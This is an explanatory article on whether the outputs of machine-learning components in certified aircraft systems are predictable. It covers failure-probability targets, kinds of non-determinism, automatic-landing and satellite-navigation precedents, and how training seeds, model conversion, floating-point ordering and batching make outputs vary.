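# Predictability of non-deterministic machine-learning outputs in certified systems

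## What certification asks for and how machine-learning outputs vary

Certification is an authority's acceptance of evidence that a product meets its safety requirements. A company that wants to sell an airliner must show that the aircraft and its equipment will work in the conditions in which it will fly, and that the consequences will stay within set limits when something goes wrong. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies civil aircraft in Europe, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does so in the United States. Railways, medical devices and road vehicles have their own arrangements.

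Machine learning is a way of making software in which an algorithm fits a mathematical model to examples, instead of a programmer writing out the steps. Manufacturers want it for tasks that are hard to put into rules, such as finding a runway in a camera image. In practice, such software sometimes makes mistakes, and some of it returns different outputs for the same input. Certified equipment has to behave predictably. For large aeroplanes, EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* and the paragraphs that follow it require the equipment pilots use to behave in a way that is "predictable and unambiguous". "Predictable" can mean that identical inputs give identical outputs, or that engineers know beforehand how often and by how much the outputs will be wrong.

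### Severity classes and probability targets

Safety analysis of an aircraft system starts from its failure conditions, which are effects on the aircraft and its occupants caused by one or more failures or errors. Engineers classify these conditions by severity, and paragraph 25.1309 of the European and American rules requires more severe conditions to be less probable.

| Class | Typical effect | Term in the rules | Average probability per flight hour |
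|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | Order of 10⁻³ or less, for reference only |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | Remote | Order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too burdened to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | Order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
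| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | Order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

The probability in the last column is an average over a fleet. EASA defines it as the number of times engineers expect the condition to occur during the life of all aircraft of a type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. If 1,000 aircraft of a type each fly 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 60 million hours. A condition with a probability of 10⁻⁵ would occur about 600 times in that fleet, and one at 10⁻⁷ about six times. At 10⁻⁹ the expected number is 0.06, so the chance that the condition ever occurs in the fleet is about one in seventeen.

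The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from historical accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe causes. About a tenth of those accidents came from aircraft systems. New designs should do no worse, which gives a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. That total cannot be checked until every system on the aircraft has been analysed numerically, so the rule-makers assumed, arbitrarily by EASA's own account, that an aircraft has about a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions. They gave each an equal share of the total, which is 10⁻⁹ per hour.

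The targets are also approximate. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the agency's guidance on the American version of the rule, a calculated probability may exceed the 10⁻⁵ target by a factor of two, or the two lower targets by a factor of three, and still count as "on the order of" the target. Meeting a target is some evidence of compliance but may not be enough. For catastrophic conditions, the FAA generally regards a purely numerical argument as insufficient because the inputs to the calculation are uncertain. Both agencies also require that no single failure cause a catastrophic failure condition, whatever its calculated probability.

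### Development assurance levels

Probabilities suit parts that wear out, such as relays, because engineers can estimate their failure rates from service records. A programming mistake, by contrast, is in every copy of the program and takes effect whenever the triggering conditions arise. Engineers used to look for such mistakes by testing a system exhaustively. Both agencies accept that exhaustive testing of complex systems is either impossible, because nobody can list all the states the system may be in, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run.

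Development assurance takes its place. This is the planned and systematic work of finding and correcting mistakes in requirements, design and implementation until there is adequate confidence that few dangerous ones remain. The development assurance level sets how rigorous that work must be, from A, the most demanding, to E. In the simplest case, a function gets level A if its failure would be catastrophic, B if hazardous, C if major, D if minor and E if the failure would have no effect on safety. Levels apply both to functions and to items, the separate pieces of software or hardware that carry out a function. A designer who splits a function between independent items can sometimes justify a lower level for each.

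In its *Concept Paper*, the guidance for applicants who want to use machine learning, EASA planned to initially accept no machine-learning components containing items at level A or B. It also ruled out the usual reductions in level for items inside such components. Its reasons were a lack of operating experience and a lack of agreed ways to meet the hardest objectives at the highest levels.

### Training, the frozen model and inference

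The example throughout is a camera-based landing aid. A camera in the nose of an aircraft photographs the ground ahead during the approach. A neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters, computes where the four corners of the runway lie in each image. Conventional software then uses those corners to work out the aircraft's position relative to the runway. EASA includes a similar visual landing guidance system, from a joint project with the company Daedalean, among the use cases for its guidance.

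To build the network by supervised learning, engineers collect a large number of images and label each one with the true corner positions. A cost function measures the distance between the network's output and the label, and a learning algorithm changes the parameters step by step to reduce that distance. The engineers keep some of the labelled images out of the fitting, using one part to tune the settings of the process and another to test the result. They then freeze the parameters to produce the trained model. They usually have to convert this model before it will run on the aircraft's computer, and the converted version is called the inference model. Inference means computing the output h(x) for a new image x, where h is the frozen network and stays the same from one flight to the next.

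Some systems keep learning in service instead of being frozen beforehand, but work on certification has mostly set them aside. In *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, a survey by researchers at Airbus and the University of Toulouse, Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) considered only models that finish learning before installation. They thought this restriction a reasonable first step, and expected that under it the regulations could stay as they are but the technical standards beneath them would have to change.

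In conventional development, engineers write complete requirements and trace each line of code to one of them. Neither practice works for a neural network trained to recognise runways. Developers train it on images because nobody can write down every way a runway may look through an imperfect camera in every weather and light, and no single parameter of the trained network corresponds to a requirement. Developers therefore can't make the usual argument that the software meets its requirements and does nothing else, so the evidence has to come largely from the data and from the behaviour of the finished network.

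### Four things called non-determinism

The working group behind Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, drew its members from the aerospace, rail and car industries. It named as one of the two main differences between machine learning and classical software that learning algorithms are "fundamentally stochastic", while classical solutions are essentially deterministic. As a remark about learning this is fair. Applied to the equipment on board it misleads, because people use "non-deterministic" for at least four separate things:

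- random choices during training;
- different outputs from one frozen model on one input;
- large changes in output after tiny changes in input;
- errors that occur at a statistical rate because the inputs met in operation are random.

Training normally starts from random parameter values and goes through the examples in a random order. Two runs on the same images therefore produce different networks, which may place a corner slightly differently or fail on different images. Delseny and colleagues describe one mechanism, optimisation error, in which the algorithm searches for the parameters that fit the data best but may stop at ones that are only better than nearby alternatives. Where it stops depends on where it started. Once the engineers freeze the parameters, this randomness no longer affects the installed system. However, the test results in the certification file apply only to that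 set of parameters, so a developer who trains again has a new network to test.

"Non-determinism" properly means that the output of one frozen model varies even when the input and the known state of the system are unchanged. Its opposite is determinism, or repeatability, where the same input to the same system in the same state gives the same output. A frozen network is a fixed formula, so a lack of repeatability has to come either from how a computer evaluates the formula, such as the order in which parallel processors add rounded numbers, or from a random draw the designer deliberately included. Delseny and colleagues set aside the effects of floating-point arithmetic as an implementation matter.

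Sensitivity to the input is a property of the formula h itself. Two images x and x′ may differ too little for a person to see, while the outputs h(x) and h(x′) are far apart. Vidot and colleagues treat this under adversarial robustness, a model's ability to keep its output the same while the input varies within some region. An attacker may cause the small variation, but noise in the camera's sensor can also cause it.

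Statistical errors need no instability at all. A frozen network is right about some images and wrong about others, and the division between them is fixed. What varies is which images the aircraft meets. Write X for an image that operation happens to supply, Y for the true corner positions and t for the largest acceptable error. The failure probability is then

P( ‖h(X) − Y‖ > t ).

Here h is a fixed function, and the randomness is all in X and Y.

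The landing aid can be repeatable and still too sensitive to small changes in its input. Suppose its engineers run one stored image through the frozen network a thousand times on the aircraft's computer, and the corner positions agree to the last bit every time. The same holds for every other image they try, so the system is fully repeatable. Now suppose the aircraft stands still at the end of the runway while the camera keeps taking pictures. Sensor noise makes each picture very slightly different from the one before, and on some of them a corner jumps by forty pixels. To a pilot watching the display, this looks exactly like a computer that gives different results for the same input. An engineer can tell the difference by recording one of those pictures and replaying it. If the corner lands in the same wrong place each time, the network is repeatable but too sensitive.

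Suppose also that the engineers assemble a million images representative of the approaches the aircraft will fly, and that the network misplaces the runway on 200 of them. It fails on those 200 every time and never on the rest. An aircraft that encounters images from this population at random will get a wrong position from about one in 5,000, and making the network more repeatable will not change that rate. The rate will change with the weather. If the 200 failures are mostly images with low sun on a wet surface, an operator who flies many winter mornings will see a higher rate from the same network. A failure rate therefore means little without its operational design domain, the specified range of conditions within which the machine-learning component must perform as intended.

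Errors of this sort do not fit neatly into the vocabulary of paragraph 25.1309. EASA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part can no longer function as intended, and an error, on the development side, as a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. (In machine learning, "error" also means the distance between an output and the truth.) When a network that has not malfunctioned fails to detect a runway, no part has broken and no engineer can identify a faulty line of code. The effect on the aircraft is the same however the miss is classified, so the safety analysis has to count it.

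The severity of a wrong output depends on how the aircraft uses it. A wrong position on a display that the pilot uses as a cross-check in clear weather may be minor. If an autopilot follows the same wrong position close to the ground and nothing else on board can catch the error, the result could be catastrophic. On a plain reading of the single-failure requirement, such a design would be unacceptable however rarely the network erred.

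EASA's definition of learning assurance, the counterpart of development assurance for trained models, covers the two properties that remain uncertain even when a network's outputs are repeatable. The agency asks for sufficient robustness, which concerns sensitivity to the input, and sufficient generalisation, which concerns performance on images the network has never seen. It also asks for the correction of errors in the learning process.

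### Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty

Engineers cannot tell from a failure rate why the network fails, and the remedy depends on the cause. They distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and which more data could reduce.

Haze over the far end of the runway causes aleatory uncertainty. Several slightly different corner positions are compatible with the same blurred image, and even unlimited training images would not determine which one is correct. If the developer collected only a handful of images of snow-covered runways, the network's poor performance on snow reflects epistemic uncertainty, and collecting more images on winter flights should improve it. Separately trained networks mostly agree where images are plentiful and clear, but the random choices made in training tend to have more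 influence on the output where images are scarce.

The division between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty is not always clear. Delseny and colleagues attribute three errors to learning. One of them, estimation error, arises because the training images are only a sample, and it is plainly epistemic. Another, approximation error, arises because no setting of the parameters in the chosen type of network reproduces the true relation exactly. More images will not remove this error, but it is not random, and a different network might reduce it. Aleatory uncertainty also depends on what the system measures. An infrared camera, for example, may see through some of the haze that blocks an ordinary one. A developer can address epistemic uncertainty by gathering more images or excluding snow from the operational design domain. To deal with haze, the developer has to add a sensor, narrow the domain,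 or accept the resulting errors and count them against the probability target.

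## Two meanings of predictability

Engineers disagree about whether "predictable" in certification should mean that a system is repeatable or that its failure rate is known. A runway-finding network can have either property without the other.

### The case for repeatability

Much of the daily work of software certification depends on getting the same output each time from the same input. A tester supplies an input, compares the output with the expected one and records a pass or a fail. When the software is repeatable, a pass holds until somebody changes the software or the computer, so results accumulate. If the software isn't repeatable, a pass describes only a single run, and engineers who change the software and rerun their tests can't tell whether a new output comes from the change or from chance.

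Repeatability matters even more once something has gone wrong. Suppose an airline reports that the landing aid put the runway in the wrong place, and sends the recorded image. If the network is repeatable, the engineers can replay the image, see the fault, make a repair and replay the image again to check it. If the fault appears on only one run in 10,000, they will need about 10,000 replays to see it once. Even if their repair did nothing, there would be a 37% chance that the fault would not appear in another 10,000 replays. Replaying the recorded inputs would help accident investigators even less, because it would only show them possible outputs, and they want to know which one the system produced.

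Some aircraft systems run the same calculation on two computers and compare the results in flight. If healthy computers always agree exactly, any difference reveals a fault in one of them. If they may differ slightly, the designers have to allow a tolerance, and faults that cause differences within the tolerance go unnoticed.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026), a preprint that also promotes its author's own framework for documents governing AI, traces the problem to the requirements. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, has developers link each requirement to code and to tests. Zietsman argues that this presupposes that the same input gives the same output, which then lies either inside or outside the specified behaviour. If a system's outputs vary by design, repeating a test can't show that its behaviour is unambiguous. This is a fair point about the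 case he describes, a language model that chooses its words partly by random draws. But he also applies it to trained neural networks in general, which is too broad, because a frozen network can be perfectly repeatable and still have no parameter that traces to a requirement.

Pilots also learn what to expect from their equipment and notice when it does something else. The FAA expects automatic steering after touchdown to bring the aircraft to the runway centreline in a "smooth, timely, and predictable manner", according to its May 2026 guidance on low-visibility landing, *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*. The agency accepts minor overshoots but not sustained oscillations. No two landings have the same wind, weight and speed, so pilots never see identical inputs and instead learn a pattern with some variation. Engineers are in a similar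 position, because a replay shows how the system handles images they already have, but in flight it will process new ones.

### The case for a known distribution

EASA's *Concept Paper* defines predictability as the degree to which one can correctly forecast a system's state quantitatively. It adds that a lack of information or excessive complexity could limit predictability. The definition does not mention identical outputs.

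On this definition, a repeatable system can be hard to predict. A pseudo-random number generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed, but an observer who doesn't know the seed can't forecast the next number. Conversely, a system that isn't repeatable can be predictable over many trials. A single throw of a fair die can't be forecast, but 6,000 throws will give about 1,000 sixes, with the count falling between roughly 940 and 1,060 about 95% of the time.

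The definition is open to argument. A "state" could mean the particular output for a particular image, which cannot be forecast from a failure rate. Predictability can also differ from reliability, which EASA defines separately as the probability that an item will perform its function without failure for a stated time under stated conditions, although a defender of repeatability might complain that the other side has merely renamed reliability. For example, one landing aid might misplace the runway on 1% of images in every kind of weather, while another does so on 0.1% of images overall but on anything from none to 5% in a given week, for unknown reasons. The second aid is more reliable, but the first is more predictable because a forecast of its errors next week will be close to correct.

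Aviation Today reported in 2020 that Luuk van Dijk, the founder and chief executive of Daedalean, had called worry about non-determinism "a bit of a red herring". Daedalean sells machine-learning systems for aircraft and was developing one with the avionics maker Avidyne, so he had a commercial interest in this view. He said that the system itself is perfectly reproducible, and that the remaining work is to show that the training and test data represent the randomness of the real world. According to the same report, he thought it would be a big mistake to let through a system that gives different outputs for the same input. He also conceded that nothing in the development process guarantees at most one failure in 10⁷ flight hours.

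### Three properties written out

Write h(x, ω) for the output of the landing aid on image x. The symbol ω stands for whatever may differ between two runs with the same input and the same known state, such as the timing of parallel processors or a deliberate random draw. Let D be the set of images in the operational design domain, and let A(x) be the set of acceptable outputs for x, for instance all corner positions within five pixels of the true ones. X is again a random image from operation. Three different properties could then count as predictability:

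1. Repeatability: h(x, ω) = h(x, ω′) for every x in D and every ω and ω′.
2. Statistical bound: P( h(X, ω) ∈ A(X) ) ≥ 1 − p, where both X and ω are random.
3. Envelope: h(x, ω) ∈ A(x) for every x in D and every ω.

Four imaginary landing aids show how these come apart, with p set at one in 1,000.

| Landing aid | Repeatable | Meets the statistical bound | Stays in the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
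| Always marks the same four points, whatever the image | Yes | No | No |
| Finds the corners correctly, but on one run in a million returns random positions | No | Yes | No |
| Is never wrong by more than two pixels, then adds a random shift of up to one pixel | No | Yes | Yes |
| Always fails on the same 200 images in a million and never on the others | Yes | Yes | No |

The first two devices show that neither repeatability nor the statistical bound implies the other. The third device's outputs change from run to run, but its total error can't exceed three pixels, so this variation wouldn't harm anyone relying on a five-pixel tolerance. Staying in the envelope implies the statistical bound for any p, however often each kind of image occurs. If an operator flies more winter mornings than the developer assumed, a statistical bound may therefore fail, but an envelope still holds as long as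 the flights stay within the domain.

EASA's definition of a stable model also applies to every case. Whenever two inputs x and x′ differ by less than δ, the outputs f(x) and f(x′) must differ by less than ε. This limits how far the output may move but does not require it to be correct, so the device that always marks the same four points is perfectly stable even when those points are wrong.

### Touchdown points in automatic landing

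Aviation authorities have long approved automatic landing systems based on the distribution of their touchdown points. These systems land the aircraft when the pilots can see little or nothing, and wind and turbulence cause the wheels to touch down at a different point each time. In its early guidance, the FAA (1968) limited the total spread along the runway to 1,500 feet around a nominal point, on a two-sigma basis. If the touchdown points follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them lie within that stretch. The FAA (1999) later included this material in AC 120-28D, its criteria for landing in the lowest visibility. The 2026 guidance and a companion document on operations have since replaced that circular.

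The modern limits concern the rare landings outside the stretch of runway. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) and its guidance give two sets of acceptable probabilities per landing. One applies when every variable follows its expected distribution, and the other when the applicant holds one variable at its worst value while the rest vary.

| Event | All variables vary | One variable at its worst |
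|---|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 60 m beyond the threshold | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Touchdown too far along the runway | 10⁻⁶ (beyond 823 m) | 10⁻⁵ (beyond 914 m) |
| Outer landing gear more than 21 m from the centreline of a 45 m runway | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Load above the structural limit | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Bank so steep that a wingtip, engine or propeller touches first | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

The FAA has the same figures as the middle column for ordinary conditions. They are much harder to meet than the 1968 limit. If touchdown points were normally distributed and centred between 60 m and 823 m, a system that only just met the old limit would have a standard deviation of 375 feet (114 m). It would land short about four times in 10,000, some 400 times more often than the modern figure allows. To meet that figure, it would need a standard deviation of about 80 m.

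Manufacturers demonstrate a probability of 10⁻⁶ by simulation rather than by landing an aircraft millions of times. They build the simulation from the aircraft's equations of motion, the ground effect near the runway, the landing gear and the autopilot. Each run draws a wind, a weight, a centre of gravity, a radio-beam error and other conditions from their expected distributions, and computes where the wheels touch. The authorities supply acceptable models of wind, turbulence and wind shear. The manufacturer then flies test landings, typically about 100, and compares the recordings with the simulation.

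Those flights test the simulation but could not establish the probability by themselves. A system that landed outside the limits once in 1,000 landings would still have a 90% chance of completing 100 landings within them. The claim of 10⁻⁶ therefore depends on the physics in the simulation and on the assumed distributions of wind and the other inputs. Even with these, estimating the far tail takes further work. *Ultra-low risk assessment under the confirmed compliance of automatic aircraft landing characteristics* (Aleksandrovskaya, Ardalionova and Kirillin, 2016) considers two ways of approximating it, one with a Pareto distribution, whose tail falls off slowly, and one with splines, which are smooth curves joined end to end.

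Engineers can also use the distribution to set a safety margin. In one method EASA accepts for calculating landing distance, the applicant takes the average distance from the threshold to the touchdown point, adds three standard deviations and multiplies the result by 1.15. The runway is then long enough for nearly all the places where the pilots might touch down, even though they do not know the exact point in advance.

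The randomness in an automatic landing comes mainly from the air, so this precedent does not by itself justify a computer that varies from run to run. A closer precedent is the head-up display that shows steering commands for a manual landing in low visibility, because the pilot following them never responds in exactly the same way twice. The FAA requires these landings to meet the same touchdown limits as automatic ones. It asks applicants to treat individual pilot performance as a variable, and for a new design it typically expects at least 1,000 simulated landings and 100 real ones, flown by pilots of varied experience. The agency therefore already accepts a non-repeatable element in a critical task when the applicant has measured the variation it produces, although in this case the element is a pilot, who can also notice that the approach is going wrong and climb away.

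### Protection levels in satellite navigation

A satellite-navigation receiver can't know its own position error, since it would then simply correct it. It computes a limit that the error will very rarely exceed. The European Space Agency (ESA) explains the idea with four terms:

- the alert limit is the largest error the operation can tolerate without a warning;
- the integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit at any moment;
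- the protection level is a statistical limit on the error, calculated so that the chance of exceeding it is no greater than the target integrity risk;
- the time to alert is the longest permitted delay between the system going out of tolerance and the warning.

For normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ and a target risk of 10⁻⁷, the protection level is 5.33σ. If a receiver's σ is 3 m, its protection level is 16 m, whereas 95% of its errors are smaller than 5.9 m. With an alert limit of 35 m, the receiver can guide the approach. If the satellites move into a less favourable arrangement and σ rises to 7 m, the protection level becomes 37 m and the receiver must stop guiding the approach, although its actual error may still be tiny.

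In the United States, the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) broadcasts corrections and integrity information to aircraft. Walter's *WAAS MOPS* describes how the receiver has to decode a 250-bit message every second and combine the corrections for each satellite, which are spread over several messages, with its own measurements. The receiver reaches the required integrity level of 10⁻⁷ only if it applies all of this correctly. The protection level changes during the flight with the information the receiver has, whereas an applicant works out the touchdown limits once for the whole approval.

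Real errors do not follow a normal distribution exactly, especially when equipment breaks. Engineers therefore use a wider distribution whose tails cover the real ones, and deal separately with faults such as a drifting satellite clock or a disturbance in the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper layer of the atmosphere. A threat model for each fault describes how large the error can become and how it develops over time. In *Integrity Lessons from the WAAS Integrity Performance Panel*, Walter, Enge and DeCleene concluded from their work on the American system that validated threat models are essential for defining what the system protects against and calculating how well it does so. They also wanted the safety case to include faults just too small for the system to detect.

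### Failures an average can hide

A network can have a low average failure rate and still fail every time in some places. Suppose one approach in 200,000 is to a particular island runway, and the network gives a wrong position on every approach to that runway but on no others. Its failure rate is 5 × 10⁻⁶ over all approaches, but 100% for crews flying to the island.

Repeatability does not help when a network fails on an image, because a repeatable network will fail on that image every time. A network with some random variation might succeed on a second attempt.

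Regulators who approve automatic landing systems answer this objection by adding conditions. The European table has its last column because an average over all winds and weights could hide a dangerous combination of the two. EASA treats wind slightly differently, taking into account how often pilots land in winds of a given strength. For a particular runway, where the slope, altitude and radio-beam characteristics are no longer random, EASA lets applicants use the figures in the last column as the test of success. The FAA forbids applicants to lower a failure probability on the grounds that most landings don't use the system.

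In the notation above, the applicant divides operation into recognisable conditions and meets a limit in each of them:

P( h(X, ω) ∉ A(X) | C = c ) ≤ q for every condition c on the list.

If a single condition covers all of operation, the limit on failure probability is the ordinary statistical bound. If each condition contains only one exact image, a repeatable system either always fails or never fails in that condition, so it can meet any limit below 100% only by never failing, which is the envelope property. How finely to divide operation between these extremes is a practical choice. Each condition must be one that pilots or designers can recognise beforehand and that lasts long enough to matter, such as a runway, a season or a faulty satellite.

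Walter, Enge and DeCleene write that in satellite navigation for aviation, the requirement of 10⁻⁷ applies in principle to "each and every approach" and is not an average over conditions. Pullen, Walter and Enge (2011) explain in *Integrity for Non-Aviation Users*, in GPS World, how engineers apply this to a ground station that supports landings at an airport. The engineers divide the whole system's integrity risk of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach among the possible causes. If a fault is more likely than its share of the total, they assume that it will certainly happen, and in the worst possible way.

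The FAA applies similar reasoning to automatic landings guided by such a station. A satellite fault might affect one approach in 10,000 and make the aircraft land short in one of every 1,000 affected approaches. The combined probability is 10⁻⁷, which is below 10⁻⁶. But the FAA requires the applicant to assume that the fault is present, however rare it is. The probability of a short landing is then 10⁻³, which exceeds the limit of 10⁻⁵. The applicant may count the ground station's ability to detect the fault. If the station catches 999 of every 1,000 such faults, the probability falls to 10⁻⁶ and the design passes.

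Pullen and colleagues argue that this caution leads to larger error bounds and a service that is available less of the time, and that users outside aviation, such as drivers and ships, do not need it. These drawbacks are easier to justify for an aircraft close to the ground, because the crew can usually climb away and try again or go elsewhere.

### Rare errors without a physical model

The people who set these limits could list the dangerous conditions because they understood where the errors came from. An autopilot lands long because of a tailwind, a light aircraft or a beam error, and the same equations of motion apply in a five-knot tailwind and a ten-knot one. Engineers can therefore use measurements from landings in ordinary weather to help predict landings in extreme weather. A satellite clock or a ground receiver can go wrong in a limited number of ways, and its designers know most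 of them.

Little of this carries over to a runway-finding network. If its corner errors on ordinary images look normally distributed with a standard deviation of two pixels, an error of 40 pixels is 20 standard deviations away, and the normal distribution gives it a probability below 10⁻⁸⁰. Yet the network could easily make such an error on 200 images in a million, because large errors often have a different cause from small ones. Small errors may come from blur and limited resolution, while a large one occurs when the network mistakes a taxiway or a wet road for the runway. Engineers cannot estimate how often that happens by measuring the small errors. A distribution with a heavier tail would give a less absurd probability, but there would be no physical reason to trust it.

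The FAA's existing framework mentions a vision system that senses the runway's surface, lights or markings as one possible way to establish the flight path, if the applicant can show that it is feasible. An engineer can use geometry to calculate the position error that a given corner error produces and include that calculation in a landing simulation, but the distribution of corner errors is missing. For satellite guidance, the FAA publishes an acceptable error model, and an applicant who uses a different one has to document its basis and validity. The maker of a runway-finding network would have to supply the whole error model, including rare errors, largely from test images.

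## Why one model can give different outputs, and how to prevent it

Engineers can use test images to predict how a landing aid will behave in flight only if the installed network gives the same outputs as the one they tested. Differences can arise when engineers train the network, when they convert it for the aircraft's computer, and each time that computer runs it. Strictly, only variation at run time is non-determinism, because a change in training or conversion produces a different model.

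### Random choices in training

A training program uses a pseudo-random number generator to set the initial parameters and the order of the examples, so changing the generator's seed produces a different network. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports an experiment in which a language model with 300 million parameters was trained five times under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the final loss (the value of the cost function) was 0.0076 when only the initial parameters changed, 0.0072 when only the order of the data changed, and 0.0082 when both changed. Either source alone therefore produced most of the variation seen with both. Two independent effects of these sizes would have combined to a standard deviation of about 0.0105.

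Much smaller disturbances can have a similar effect. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) recounts that Summers and Dinneen changed the initial parameters by a single bit and got vastly different models. Hardware can cause disturbances this small, because processors training a network together may round their sums differently from run to run. How much this matters seems to depend on the case. *The FID Lottery* (2026) describes training an image generator 24 times with every random choice fixed, so that only the rounding varied. It concludes that the deliberate random choices, not the rounding, caused the spread in image quality.

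Networks that differ only in their random seed can have nearly the same accuracy but very different robustness. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits. For each network, they counted how many of 100 test images a verification program could prove safe, meaning that no change to the image up to a given size would alter the answer. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points across the ten networks. At the size of change where the networks differed most, the program proved an average of 54.3% of the images safe, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Le and Cao stopped each training run once accuracy reached 99.4%, which exaggerates the contrast somewhat. A missing proof may also mean only that the program reached its five-minute limit. Even so, engineers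 who retrain a landing aid and get the same accuracy as before have little reason to assume the same robustness to sensor noise.

Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, ran 186 experiments with 100 seeds each on image classifiers and time-series forecasting models. The results often did not follow a normal distribution, and the forecasting models produced nearly three times as many unusually poor runs as the image classifiers. A developer who tries three seeds could easily miss such a run, then get one the next time they retrain the model.

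To make training repeatable, engineers fix every seed, keep the same hardware and software versions, and choose deterministic versions of each operation. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has a setting that raises an error when an operation has no deterministic version, according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026). Engineers have to control the whole chain of hardware and software, because fixing a single component did not reduce the overall variation in work by Zhuang and colleagues, cited by Coakley and Gundersen. For a system with frozen parameters, repeatable training mainly helps engineers rebuild the network later, or separate the effect of a deliberate change from chance. In the Concept Paper already mentioned, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, EASA asks applicants to analyse the stability of their learning algorithms and names random initialisation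 as a possible source of instability.

### Conversion for the aircraft's computer

The trained model normally uses more precise numbers than the aircraft's computer can process quickly. Engineers may therefore round the parameters to a fixed-point format, whose values are evenly spaced. With a spacing of 1/128, for instance, 0.7312 becomes 94/128, or about 0.7344. A new mathematical library may also add numbers in a different order or approximate a function differently.

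Another change affects convolution, the operation in which a network slides a small filter across an image. The direct method needs six multiplications to compute two neighbouring outputs of a filter with three weights. A Winograd algorithm rearranges the algebra so that it needs only four, plus some extra additions. The two methods would give identical results in exact arithmetic, but the computer rounds at different points in each, so the results differ slightly.

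EASA deals with these differences in four of its objectives for putting the model onto the target computer.

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| IMP-01 | Write the requirements for implementation, including the tolerances for comparing the inference model's outputs with those of the trained model |
| IMP-04 | Identify every conversion or optimisation after training and validate its effect on behaviour and performance |
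| IMP-06 | Verify that no step has adversely altered the properties the model is supposed to keep |
| IMP-07 | Assess how the training platform differs from the one used to verify the inference model, and whether the differences matter |

The agency allows optimisations such as fixed-point arithmetic and Winograd algorithms, as long as they do not change the model's behaviour beyond the tolerances. If an optimisation causes a larger change, the applicant must take it back to the learning process and verify it there.

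A tolerance uses up part of the permitted error. Write h for the trained model, g for the inference model, y for the true corner positions and τ for the tolerance. If ‖g(x) − h(x)‖ ≤ τ and ‖h(x) − y‖ ≤ t − τ, then

‖g(x) − y‖ ≤ t.

If the acceptable error is five pixels and the tolerance is 0.1 pixels, the trained model's error has to stay within 4.9 pixels. This reasoning works for a particular image only if the tolerance holds for that image, which a small average difference over the test set does not guarantee. The reasoning also fails for yes-or-no decisions. If the landing aid reports a runway only when a score exceeds 0.5, a rounding difference that moves the score from 0.5001 to 0.4999 makes the runway disappear from the display.

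EASA expects that applicants will need specific methods such as formal proof to meet IMP-06. It waives IMP-07 for an applicant who verifies all the model's properties with the inference model on the target platform. This verification is the most direct remedy, because the engineers test the numbers the aircraft will use. It requires test time on the aircraft's own hardware, and the engineers have to repeat it when they change the converter, the library or the processor.

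### The order of additions

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1004 to 1000, then adds the second 4 and gets 1000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 = 1008 rounds to 1010. Real computers round in binary and usually keep more digits, but their totals depend on the order of addition in the same way.

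A single layer of a neural network may add thousands of products. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip with many cores working in parallel, can divide such a sum among its cores. If each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, an operation called an atomic add, the order of the additions depends on which cores finish first. The same input can then give a different total on each run.

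Developers can avoid this variation in outputs by combining the partial sums in a fixed order. For example, to add 100 numbers, five cores can add 20 each, and the program then adds the five results in the same order every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes the loss of speed as negligible for the vast majority of neural-network operations, though a few become much slower.

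The company found that this race between cores does not fully explain why large language models give varying answers, although many engineers had blamed it, because computing a typical language model's output involves no atomic adds. Its engineers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same bits every time.

### Results that depend on the batch

The variation came from batching. A server that runs a language model processes several users' requests together to use the hardware more efficiently. The low-level programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up their sums according to the batch size. With many requests, each core can add up a whole sum by itself. With only a few, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum between several cores, which changes the order of addition. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many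 other people are using the server.

The server as a whole is still repeatable, since exactly the same set of requests produces the same outputs. It is non-deterministic for a single user, who neither controls nor knows the other requests in the batch. Such a system meets the definition of repeatability only if its "known state" includes the batch.

Thinking Machines Lab set the language model Qwen3-235B to always choose the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). They then gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 distinct completions, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight that he was born in "New York City". A tiny difference in a sum can change which of two continuations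 with almost equal scores the model chooses, and every later token depends on the ones before it.

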